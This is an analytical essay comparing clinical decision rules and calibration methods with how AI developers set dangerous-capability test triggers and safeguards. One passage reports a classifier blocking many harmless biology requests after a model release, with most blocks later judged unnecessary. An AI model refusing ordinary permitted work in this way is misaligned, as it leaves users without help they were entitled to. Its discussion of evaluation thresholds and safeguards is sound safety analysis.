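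The NEXUS criteria apply the same logic to neck injuries. A doctor may skip the X-ray only if the patient meets all five conditions: no tenderness along the midline of the neck, no sign of nerve damage, normal alertness, no intoxication, and no painful injury elsewhere that might distract from the neck. This "all of" rule for declaring a neck safe is also an "any of" rule for ordering an X-ray, because one unmet condition is enough. Similarly, a company that clears a model only if it fails every dangerous-capability test uses an "any of" trigger.

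*Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury* (2000) reports a test of NEXUS on 34,069 patients at 21 American centres. The criteria identified 810 of 818 neck injuries, or 99.0%. Two of the eight missed injuries were clinically significant, so sensitivity for significant injuries was 99.6%. Specificity was 12.9%, so doctors following the criteria could have avoided only about one X-ray in eight.

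NEXUS did worse against a rival, the Canadian C-spine rule, in which a doctor answers three questions. Does the patient have a high-risk feature, such as being 65 or older or having been in a dangerous kind of accident? Does the patient have any low-risk feature, such as having walked since the accident, that makes it safe to test the neck's movement? Can the patient turn their head 45 degrees each way? A worrying answer to any of these means an X-ray, so this too is an "any of" rule.

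Ian Stiell and colleagues compared the two rules in 2003, and *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, the plan for a later trial of the Canadian rule, reports their results. Of 8,283 patients, 169 had a clinically important neck injury. The Canadian rule had a sensitivity of 99.4% and NEXUS 90.7%, which works out to one missed injury against 15. The Canadian rule also had the higher specificity, 45.1% against 36.8%. It did better on both measures because it had better items. Changing *k* could not have improved both figures for NEXUS, because a different cut-off improves one only by worsening the other.

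Those figures leave out 845 patients whose doctors never tested how far they could turn their heads, although the Canadian rule required it. Seven of them had an important injury. If the rule had missed all seven, its sensitivity would have been about 95%, still higher than NEXUS's in the main comparison. Skipped items are a practical problem for any counting rule. An AI developer that runs out of time for a test needs to know in advance whether to count it as a pass or a fail, and only counting it as a pass protects sensitivity.

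One likely reason NEXUS's sensitivity fell from over 99% to about 91% is that its items leave room for opinion. When pairs of doctors examined 142 of the patients, their agreement scored 0.47 on NEXUS and 0.63 on the Canadian rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mix of patients also differed. Stiell's team enrolled only alert patients, so the alertness item could rarely flag anyone. The comparison also calls for some caution because Stiell had led the development of the Canadian rule.

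Whatever the cause, a rule that missed fewer than one important injury in 100 in its own validation study missed about one in 11 when another team tested it. The Canadian rule's specificity has also varied. Feller, Wingbermühle and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic prediction models for spinal fractures in individuals with spinal pain*, pooled ten studies of 35,544 patients and found a sensitivity of 99.9% but a specificity of 18.8%, and rated the evidence as very low certainty. An AI company's own estimate of how often its tests catch a dangerous ability would deserve at least as much doubt.

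### The sepsis criteria

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. In one way it is a closer parallel to AI than a broken ankle is, because doctors have no equivalent of an X-ray to confirm it. The current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), warns against using any single test to rule sepsis in or out. Hospitals still need a trigger, because delay can kill.

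For more than two decades, the usual trigger for diagnosing sepsis was a count of signs. A 1992 American consensus statement defined sepsis as an infection plus the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS. A patient has SIRS with at least two of four signs: an abnormally high or low temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing, and an abnormal white blood cell count. According to *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality*, more than 100 clinical trials used these criteria to select patients.

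*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2015) tested the requirement for two signs on the records of 1.17 million patients from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Of these patients, 109,663 had both an infection and organ failure, which doctors then called severe sepsis if the patient also had at least two signs of SIRS. The definition excluded the 13,278 (12.1%) who had fewer than two signs, but they were still seriously ill. In the last year of the study, 9.3% of the excluded patients died, compared with 18.3% of those who met the definition.

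The study also found no jump in the risk of death at two signs that would have justified putting the threshold there. Each additional sign multiplied the odds of death by 1.13 across the whole scale. If a patient with one sign had a 15% risk of dying, a similar patient with two would have had a risk of about 17%, but only the second patient would have met the threshold.

AI developers should expect the same difficulty with any fixed number of passes. Unless danger jumps at the third test, a model that passes two tests is nearly as worrying as one that passes three. A developer may still need a cutoff, because it either adds a safeguard or doesn't, but the cutoff then reflects how the developer weighs missed dangers against false alarms rather than a jump in the model's danger.

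SIRS also raised too many alarms. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality* cites two studies of ordinary hospital wards, in which nearly 50% and up to 64% of patients met the criteria at some point in their stay. The rule also misses one severely ill patient in eight, and no choice of *k* would fix both problems, because requiring one sign would flag even more patients and requiring three would miss more of the sick. The four signs also overlap. A fever speeds up the heart and breathing, so one cause can produce several signs at once, and a patient whose immune system is too weak to produce a fever may not show a raised white cell count either.

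In 2016 an international group redefined sepsis without SIRS and proposed a new count called qSOFA, which is positive when a patient has at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The group had found that qSOFA predicted death or a long stay in intensive care among patients with a suspected infection, but Prescott and colleagues point out that nobody had yet tested it as a way to screen for sepsis.

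Two meta-analyses compared how well qSOFA and SIRS predict death in hospital. *Performance of the quick Sequential (sepsis-related) Organ Failure Assessment score* pooled 23 studies of 146,551 patients outside intensive care. *Prognostic Accuracy of qSOFA and SIRS for Mortality in the Emergency Department* pooled only studies that followed patients forward in time.

| Setting | qSOFA sensitivity | qSOFA specificity | SIRS sensitivity | SIRS specificity |
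|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intensive care | 51% | 83% | 86% | 29% |
| Emergency departments | 43% | 89% | 80% | 39% |

If 100 of 1,000 patients with suspected infections will die, the figures in the first row imply that SIRS flags 86 of them, along with 639 patients who will survive. qSOFA flags only 153 survivors, but it also flags only 51 of those who will die. In the first meta-analysis, the two rules ranked patients about equally well, with a discrimination of 0.74 for qSOFA and 0.71 for SIRS, so switching from SIRS to qSOFA mostly meant fewer false alarms and more missed deaths. qSOFA had a larger advantage in the emergency-department studies, at 0.76 against 0.67, but it still missed more than half of the deaths.

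As a screening tool, qSOFA did even worse. In a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues describe, it caught 23.1% of sepsis cases. NEWS2, which gives more points the further a patient's vital signs are from normal, performed best. It caught 73.1%, but only about one in 15 of its alarms (6.5%) was correct. The guideline recommends that hospitals screen with SIRS, NEWS2 or one of two similar scores rather than qSOFA alone. This strong recommendation, based on moderate-certainty evidence, brings back SIRS for screening a decade after it was removed from the definition. The guideline also recommends screening in ambulances but doesn't specify a tool, partly because of the false alarms.

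A trial of 60,055 hospital patients complicates the case against qSOFA. It introduced an electronic qSOFA alert to wards in random order, together with staff training and feedback. After an alert, a nurse and then a doctor assessed the patient. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%, and patients without sepsis also benefited. The trial did not compare qSOFA with another score, and it can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the training. But it shows that an insensitive trigger can save lives if it leads to an assessment that helps any patient who is getting worse.

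Hospitals also match the response to how sure doctors are. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's guideline summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends antibiotics within about an hour when sepsis is probable. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate first. AI companies could likewise treat a low count as a reason for expert testing within a fixed time. A longer time limit gives less protection, and a company loses most of that protection if it releases the model before the testing is finished.

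### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Doctors use a likelihood ratio to measure how much a test result should change their estimate of danger. For a positive result, the ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and for a negative result, it is the miss rate divided by the specificity. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

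In the five-test example, where 5% of models are dangerous, "any of five" works best as a rule-out test. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 and lowers the probability of danger to about 1 in 20,000, while a positive result has a ratio of 1.5 and raises it only to 7%. "All five" works best as a rule-in test, because a positive result has a ratio of 1,024 and raises the probability to 98%, while a negative result lowers it only to 3.4%.

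NEXUS is a clear example of a rule-out test. In its validation study, 2.4% of patients had a neck injury. A positive result raised the probability of injury only to 2.7%, but a negative one lowered it to 0.2%. Neither sepsis rule is good at ruling out danger. In the emergency-department meta-analysis, the risk of death started at about 20% and was still 14% after a negative qSOFA and 11% after a negative SIRS. A positive qSOFA raised the risk to 50%, so qSOFA is better at confirming danger than ruling it out, which makes it a poor choice for a first screen.

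Most sets of proxy tests for AI began as rule-out tests, like the ankle rules, and they work only while some models fail. Suppose that models improve until harmless ones pass each of five tests 95% of the time and dangerous ones 99%. Even requiring all five passes, the highest possible *k*, then flags 77% of harmless models and 95% of dangerous ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

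Similarly, Fernando, Tran and colleagues (2018) found that qSOFA's specificity was only 33.3% in intensive care, compared with 79.6% in other patients. Its three signs are common in intensive care even among patients who will survive, so they are less useful there for distinguishing those patients from the ones who will die.

Once models pass nearly every test, the results can't rule out danger, and they can't confirm it either, because harmless models pass too. Anthropic has called this position a "zone of ambiguity". A company can treat every such model as dangerous, as OpenAI does when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it is then relying on its policy for doubtful cases, because the tests no longer distinguish between models.

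A rule-in test works only if harmless models almost never pass it. Cybersecurity has such tests because experts can safely let a model attack a real system under controlled conditions. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on well-protected software matched much of what the threshold describes, so OpenAI didn't need a proxy to infer the ability. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. When a set of biological proxy tests becomes too easy for models, a developer can replace it with harder proxies, but not with a direct demonstration like Astra's.

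## Does a fitted model beat a simple count?

When a developer counts passed tests, every test has the same say. A written quiz on virology adds one to the total, and so does a successful attack on a real browser. A model that scrapes past the pass mark adds as much as one that answers every question correctly. A fitted model drops both simplifications. A statistician collects past cases with known outcomes and finds the weights that best link the measurements to the outcome. The standard method in medicine is logistic regression, which has this form:

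log-odds of danger = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a measurement, and each *b* is a number the statistician estimates from the past cases. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds and can easily be converted to a probability. If every *x* is 0 or 1, every weight is the same, and the user only checks whether the total reaches *k*, the formula becomes a counting rule.

### The cost of a pass mark

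Suppose one of the five tests from the earlier example, which 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass, gives a score out of 100 with a pass mark of 50. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, and the average is 40 for harmless models and 60 for dangerous ones. If 5% of all models are dangerous, the log-odds that a model is dangerous are −9.9 + 0.139 × its score, so each extra point raises the odds by about 15%.

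| Score | Result | Probability of danger, from the score | Probability of danger, from the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Fail | 4% | 1% |
| 51 | Pass | 6% | 17% |
| 75 | Pass | 63% | 17% |

The models that score 49 and 51 are almost equally likely to be dangerous, but they fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. The model that scores 51 gets the same result as the one that scores 75, even though the latter is about ten times as likely to be dangerous. Using the pass mark instead of the full score lowers the test's discrimination from 0.88 to 0.80.

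The loss remains when a developer runs all five tests. If the developer averages the five scores and acts when the average is above 50, it misses 1.6 of the 50 dangerous models and raises 30 false alarms. Acting when "at least three of five" tests are positive misses 2.9 and raises 55. Both rules weight the tests equally, so all of the improvement comes from using the scores instead of reducing each one to a positive or negative result.

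In *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) warn medical researchers against cutting a continuous measurement in two. Doing so makes real effects considerably harder to detect, and choosing the cut-off that looks best in the data causes serious bias. According to *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, it loses as much information as throwing away a third of the data. Researchers still often do it. In 67 of the 118 studies reviewed in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, they had cut at least one continuous measurement into categories, and 56 of the 67 gave no reason.

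*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a 2026 article on coronary care, defends cut-offs when outcomes are rare. With few events, a statistician can't reliably estimate how risk rises along a scale, and a cut-off that doctors set beforehand may be more stable. OpenAI sets its indicative scores in advance, which avoids the bias of choosing whichever cut-off makes the results look best. But a developer with few cases can also average the raw scores, which keeps more information than cut-offs do and doesn't require estimating how risk rises along each scale.

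### The case for equal weights

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did better. Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula could beat the experts even if nobody had fitted its weights. He put the measurements on a common scale, gave each a plus or minus sign according to whether it should raise or lower the prediction, and added them up with equal weights. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

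| What they predicted | Cases | Measurements | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression for both groups of students but clearly worse for the patients. The number of cases is a likely reason. Dawes wrote that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per measurement to beat equal weights on new cases. The researchers fitted each regression on half the cases, which gave them about 39 per measurement in the psychiatric study but fewer than five in the study of grades. The study of professors' ratings had about 18, close to the point where Dawes expected the two methods to do equally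 well.

Equal weights can work this well because moderate changes in weights barely change the ranking. If two measurements are unrelated, a score that counts one of them double correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts the other double. If the measurements correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 sets of random weights with the correct signs for each dataset, and on average these did about as well as formulas that imitated the human judges.

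Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing what to measure and bad at combining the measurements. In one study he cited, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

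Under the frontier frameworks, a panel reads the test results and reaches a holistic judgement. Dawes's evidence suggests that the panel should instead choose and score the items, then let a formula combine the scores. However, the studies gave judges and formulas the same information, whereas a safety panel may also know that a test was broken. The panel should be able to correct or discard that test's score before the scores are combined.

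### Why regression loses on small samples

A regression fits the random variation in its sample along with the real pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted increasingly flexible curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves came closer to those 30 days, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting other days, because the most flexible curves had also fitted random warm and cold spells.

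Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction over many samples is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. Equal weights are usually biased, because the true weights are rarely equal, but they have little variance because they hardly depend on the sample. Regression has less bias and more variance, but its variance shrinks with more cases while the bias of equal weights stays the same, so with enough data regression should predict better.

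Gigerenzer and Brighton also point out that Dawes's comparison was flawed because only the regressions had to learn from one half of the cases and predict the other half. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by testing both methods on new data in 20 datasets. The task in each was to say which of two things ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*.

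| Method | Correct on old data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 77% | 68% |
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% |
| First item that separates the two | 75% | 71% |

On new data, regression lost nine points and equal weights lost four. The final one-point gap is too small to matter for most decisions, but regression no longer had an advantage to justify the extra work. The best method, in the last row, was even simpler than a count. It checks the most reliable item and moves to the next only if there is a tie, so it used an average of 2.4 of the 7.7 available items.

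Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the same 20 datasets in 2018 and reached a different conclusion about why counting works. They started from ridge regression, which chooses weights *w* to minimise

(prediction error)² + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalty θ pulls all the weights towards zero. With almost no penalty, the method is close to ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues fixed the sign of every weight in advance and proved that as the penalty grows without limit, the weights shrink but become equal relative to one another, so the method becomes a count. A count is therefore a regression with an infinitely strong prior, meaning an assumption that no data can change.

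A fitted model with a moderate penalty beat counting in all 20 datasets, at every sample size tested. Even with almost no penalty, the model beat counting, because the signs of its weights didn't have to be learned from the data. In the 1999 comparison, regression could give a weight the wrong sign. An AI developer can largely avoid that error, since it knows beforehand that success on a test of dangerous ability should not lower the estimate of danger. If the developer had outcomes to fit, it would do better to pull the weights towards equality than to set them equal.

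Şimşek and Buckmann's *Learning From Small Samples* compared the methods on 63 datasets. Counting was generally the most accurate when the methods had only a few examples to learn from. After training on half of each dataset, logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time and counting 72.5%. It takes many more examples to estimate how much weight an item should have than to learn whether it counts for or against an outcome.

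### Comparisons on patients

Most medical comparisons of the last decade tested regression against machine learning, which finds curves and combinations of measurements automatically. These comparisons help show whether fitting more closely always improves predictions. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 282 of them. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference in discrimination was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way for a typical model. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by enough to raise a discrimination of 0.75 to about 0.81.

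The most common source of bias was how researchers tested their models. Some had adjusted a model's settings using all their data, including the cases they later tested it on. Flexible methods gain most from this error, so part of their apparent advantage was probably overfitting. The studies were also fairly small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight events per measurement, and machine learning might do better with more data.

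Newer reviews are more favourable to machine learning. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, pooled 12 studies of blocked heart arteries, with 89,143 patients. Discrimination was 0.09 higher for machine learning than for traditional methods in the same patients. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores*, a 2025 review, found the same gap for deaths after a heart attack treated with a stent (0.88 against 0.79), though that result comes from only four studies.

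These gaps probably overstate what the algorithms add. Guo and colleagues took the best machine-learning model from each dataset, and in two of the 12 studies that model was a logistic regression. The comparison was often with an older score such as Framingham, and some of the new models also used scans or heart signals. When they pooled results by method, logistic regression averaged 0.78 and two popular machine-learning methods averaged 0.81 and 0.82, with overlapping margins of error. Much of the gain may therefore come from better measurements and from refitting the model to similar patients.

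Comparisons across different groups of patients are weaker still. In *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke*, a 2025 review, regression averaged 0.79 and machine learning 0.88, but the figures come from separate studies. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) warns that such figures can't isolate the effect of the method, because the disease, the sample and the measurements also differ. The paper also compares methods on the same groups of people. On two American health surveys, a neural network ranked people about as well as its rivals, but its yes-or-no decisions were far worse once it had to apply a cut-off, as a trigger must.

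The latest AI tools still need data. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and tested three existing networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. On the study's main measure of error, the networks mostly matched a penalised logistic regression. They did better only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. The pretraining probably acts as a prior there, as the penalty does in ridge regression.

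Few of these studies included a plain count. The closest medical comparison used ambulance records, and in it NEWS2, which assigns graded points, detected about three times as many sepsis cases as the qSOFA count. NEWS2 also uses more signs and a different cut-off, so the graded points explain only part of the difference.

### When fitted weights are worth having

Whether a fitted model beats a simple count depends most on the number of past cases. With fewer than about ten cases per item, equal weights tend to match or beat regression, and with more than 15 or 20, regression tends to win. For rare outcomes, the number of events is a better guide to which method will win than the number of cases, because we can learn little from a thousand harmless cases about what dangerous ones have in common.

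Noise also favours equal weights. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work in which equal weights did well when the items explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome. Correlated items favour them too, because the total then depends less on the exact weights and a regression cannot easily separate the effects of two similar items. Fitted weights are better suited to a stable setting. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that strong relationships tend to survive a change of circumstances while finer details shift, so a model fitted to those details can lose more accuracy.

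By nearly all these criteria, equal weights suit frontier AI better than fitted ones. There are few models, their test results overlap, and developers replace tests that have become too easy. Under Dawes's rule, a developer would need results from 150 to 200 models on the same ten tests to fit weights for those tests.

The lack of catastrophes is a harder obstacle than the small sample. If a statistician fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 200 harmless releases, the best fit would give every AI model a catastrophe probability of zero, whatever its scores. Dawes discussed a similar case, in which a university wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers but can't measure that outcome, and would have to wait 20 years even if it could. The university can still choose measurements that should increase with the chance of a fulfilling career and add them up. The same method is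 reasonable for AI tests, although nobody can confirm from outcomes that it works.

A developer could fit weights to an outcome it can observe, for example by using cheap automated tests to predict the result of an expensive study with human volunteers. This would give it both passes and failures to learn from. With data on only a few dozen AI models, it should still keep the weights close to equal, and the fitted model would be only as good a guide to catastrophe as the study is.

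Another option is to fit a formula to the experts' past judgements, which requires no record of catastrophes. In all five studies that Dawes tabulated, a formula that imitated the judges predicted better than the judges did, probably because it applied their policy consistently. But such a formula would copy any mistake that the experts share, and in the same five studies a formula that weighted every factor equally did better still.

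### Weights for AI tests

Equal weighting can badly misjudge risk when some items are much more informative than others. Suppose that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass a laboratory study, that 60% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones pass each of three quizzes, and that the four results are independent within each group. At a base rate of 5%, a model that passes only the laboratory study has a 12% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes only the three quizzes has a 2% chance. A rule of "at least two of four" clears the model with the 12% chance and flags the one with the 2% chance. The ideal weight for the laboratory study is about five times that of a quiz.

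Overlapping tests cause a similar problem. If five quizzes always give the same result and a developer adds one laboratory study, the study can never change the outcome of a rule of "at least three of six". A regression with enough data would reduce the weight of the duplicates, but a count weights all six tests equally.

A developer without outcome data can deal with both problems by hand. It can average the quizzes into a single score, so that each kind of evidence counts once, and then weight each kind equally. If one kind is plainly much stronger, such as a working attack on a well-protected system, the developer can let that kind set off the trigger alone. It should make these choices before it sees a new model's results. This evidence gives little support for fine adjustments, such as giving one quiz 1.3 times the weight of another.

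### From a ranking to a probability

Equal weights have succeeded almost entirely at ranking. Dawes measured correlations, and the task in the later studies was to judge which of two things was greater. Critics complained that he had ignored how serious different mistakes are. He replied that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best students for a fixed number of places, and need only a good ranking.

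A developer setting a safeguard trigger may need safeguards for every model or for none, rather than for a fixed number of the most dangerous ones, so it has to know how dangerous a given total is. A ranking isn't enough for this, because two scores can rank cases equally well and still give very different risk estimates, as the two British heart-risk models did.

The record of equal weights shows that a small sample is a poor basis for fine differences in weight, not that developers can do without probabilities. A total of three passes has no probability until someone assigns one from past outcomes or judgement.

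## When is a predicted probability reliable enough to act on?

Suppose a developer estimates from its test results that a new AI model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Whether 2% is enough to require safeguards depends on how burdensome they are and how much harm they would prevent. Doctors face the same question when a treatment has side effects and the diagnosis is uncertain. In 1975, the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for answering it.

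### Deriving the action probability

Let *p* be the probability that the AI model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, safeguards bring a net benefit *B*, which is the harm they prevent minus what they cost. If it is harmless, they bring only a cost, *C*. On average, safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the action probability. If *B* is 99 times *C*, the action probability is 1%, so an AI model should get safeguards if it has a 2% chance of being dangerous but not if it has a 0.5% chance.

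The formula can also be used to work out, from the probability at which someone acts, how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats patients at a 5% risk is assuming that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. A developer that waited to act until danger was 50% likely would be assuming that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which would be hard to defend if the danger were a catastrophe.

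A predicted probability should be compared with a threshold for the same event. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that doctors can count the same outcome twice when the event they want to prevent, such as a new blood clot, also defines the disease. AI developers could make a similar mistake by confusing the chance that a model is dangerous with the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. They are worth having once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. If one dangerous model in ten would cause the catastrophe, the equivalent threshold for the chance that the model is dangerous is 2%. A developer that compared its estimate of catastrophe with the 2% threshold would wait until the risk was ten times too high.

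Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. If a developer cared ten times as much about a dollar of its own costs as about a dollar of damage to other people, its limit would rise from 2% to 20%. If lawmakers let developers set the action probability, they also let developers choose this weight.

The formula assumes no further tests are available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. Suppose an expert investigation catches 90% of dangerous models, has a 20% false-alarm rate and costs a tenth as much as needless safeguards. With *B* still 99 times *C*, the investigation isn't worthwhile below a probability of about 0.3%. Between 0.3% and 6.5%, the developer should investigate and add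 safeguards only if the result is positive. Above 6.5%, it should add them without investigating, because the investigation would miss one dangerous model in ten. OpenAI's deep dives suit the middle range, but its framework doesn't give a probability for either end.

### What needless safeguards cost

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests that *C* should not be treated as zero, even when *B* is a catastrophe. The company released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

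On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced these blocks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had checked that the new version still generally stopped harmful requests and research requests that could be used for good or harm. If these results are right and users kept asking the same mix of questions, Anthropic still considered at most about 15 of every 100 earlier blocks necessary.

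The blocks affected people who wanted help with laboratory results, symptoms or schoolwork. Constantin reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

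None of these sources estimates how much harm the blocks do, and safeguards have other drawbacks, such as the computing power that OpenAI uses for monitoring. So *C* is real, but nobody has published a figure for it. If a better classifier cut *C* by 85% and gave the same protection, an action probability of 1% would fall to about 0.15%, so more precise safeguards are worth switching on earlier.

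### When the stated probability is wrong

Suppose the action probability is 1% and a risk model estimates a 0.5% chance that an AI model is dangerous when the true chance is 2%. Safeguards are not triggered. With *B* at 99 times *C*, they would have brought an average benefit of 1.98*C* for an average cost of 0.98*C*, so the mistake loses *C* on average. The opposite mistake, estimating 2% when the true chance is 0.5%, loses half as much.

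A risk model can rank AI models perfectly and still clear some that need safeguards. If the limit is 1% and the risk model predicts a quarter of each AI model's true probability, it will rank them correctly but clear every one with a true probability between 1% and 4%. A large error may do no damage if the prediction stays on the same side of the limit as the true probability. An AI model with a true probability of 20% would still get safeguards if the risk model predicted 5%.

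### How to check calibration

The simplest check is to compare the sum of the predicted probabilities, which is the expected number of events, with the number observed. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI models, one risk model's probabilities added up to 294 dangerous AI models, but only 50 were dangerous, so the ratio of observed to expected events was 0.17. A well-calibrated risk model would have a ratio close to 1.

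A good average can hide errors that cancel out, so statisticians also fit this equation to the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the stated probability

The calibration slope, *b*, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones. Overfitting usually causes this. The calibration intercept, which is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means that the stated risks are too high overall.

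Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to match | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated risk and the overall event rate | Observed against expected events |
| Weak | The average, and the spread of the stated risks | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | The stated risk and the event rate at every level of risk | Calibration plot |
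| Strong | The stated risk and the event rate for every combination of measurements | Not achievable in practice |

A calibration plot has the stated risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. The analyst groups cases with similar stated risks or draws a smooth curve through them. If the model is well calibrated, the points or curve stay close to the diagonal. Analysts need the plot because the curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the intercept and slope are close to their targets. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its *P* value doesn't show what kind of error the model makes or how large it is.

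A model for predicting blocked heart arteries illustrates the two measures, the calibration intercept and slope. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, and other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the true odds of disease were on average about a third of the predicted odds. The slope was 0.63, so when the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the true odds differed by a factor of about four. The model's estimates were too high in Innsbruck, although a simple comparison of disease rates would have suggested they were too low, because blocked arteries were more common there than among the original patients (44% against 31%).

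For a trigger, the calibration plot matters most near the action probability. If that probability is 1%, there are few events at that low end of the plot to check the curve against.

### Net benefit

Calibration and discrimination don't directly show whether using a model leads to better decisions. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose. It uses a measure called net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives as

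net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

TP is the number of dangerous cases the trigger catches, FP is the number of false alarms, *n* is the number of cases and *p*ₜ is the action probability. Nine false alarms cancel out one catch at an action probability of 10%, compared with 99 at 1%.

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 AI models from the first section, 50 of them dangerous. Three risk models divide the AI models into the same two groups, of 235 and 765, and each has a discrimination of 0.85. The risk models differ only in the probabilities they assign to the groups. Net benefit is per 1,000 AI models, so a value of 20 is worth as much as catching 20 dangerous AI models with no false alarms.

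| Risk model | Stated probabilities | Net benefit, acting at 10% | Net benefit, acting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 19% and 0.7% | 23.9 | 43.1 |
| Too high | 60% and 20% | −55.6 | 40.4 |
| Too low | 5% and 0.2% | 0 | 43.1 |

When the action probability is 10%, the risk model with high estimates triggers safeguards on all 1,000 AI models, which is worse than never using safeguards. The one with low estimates never triggers them. When the action probability is 1%, the risk model with low estimates does as well as the calibrated one, because its errors no longer put estimates on the wrong side of the limit. Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of action probabilities, which helps when people disagree about how bad each kind of error is.

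Net benefit is also a way to choose the required count in a counting rule. With the five independent tests described earlier, "at least two" has a net benefit of 47.1 at an action probability of 1%, slightly higher than the 46.6 for "at least three". At 10%, "at least three" is far better, with a net benefit of 41.0 compared with 21.9 for "at least two".

### The Epic Sepsis Model

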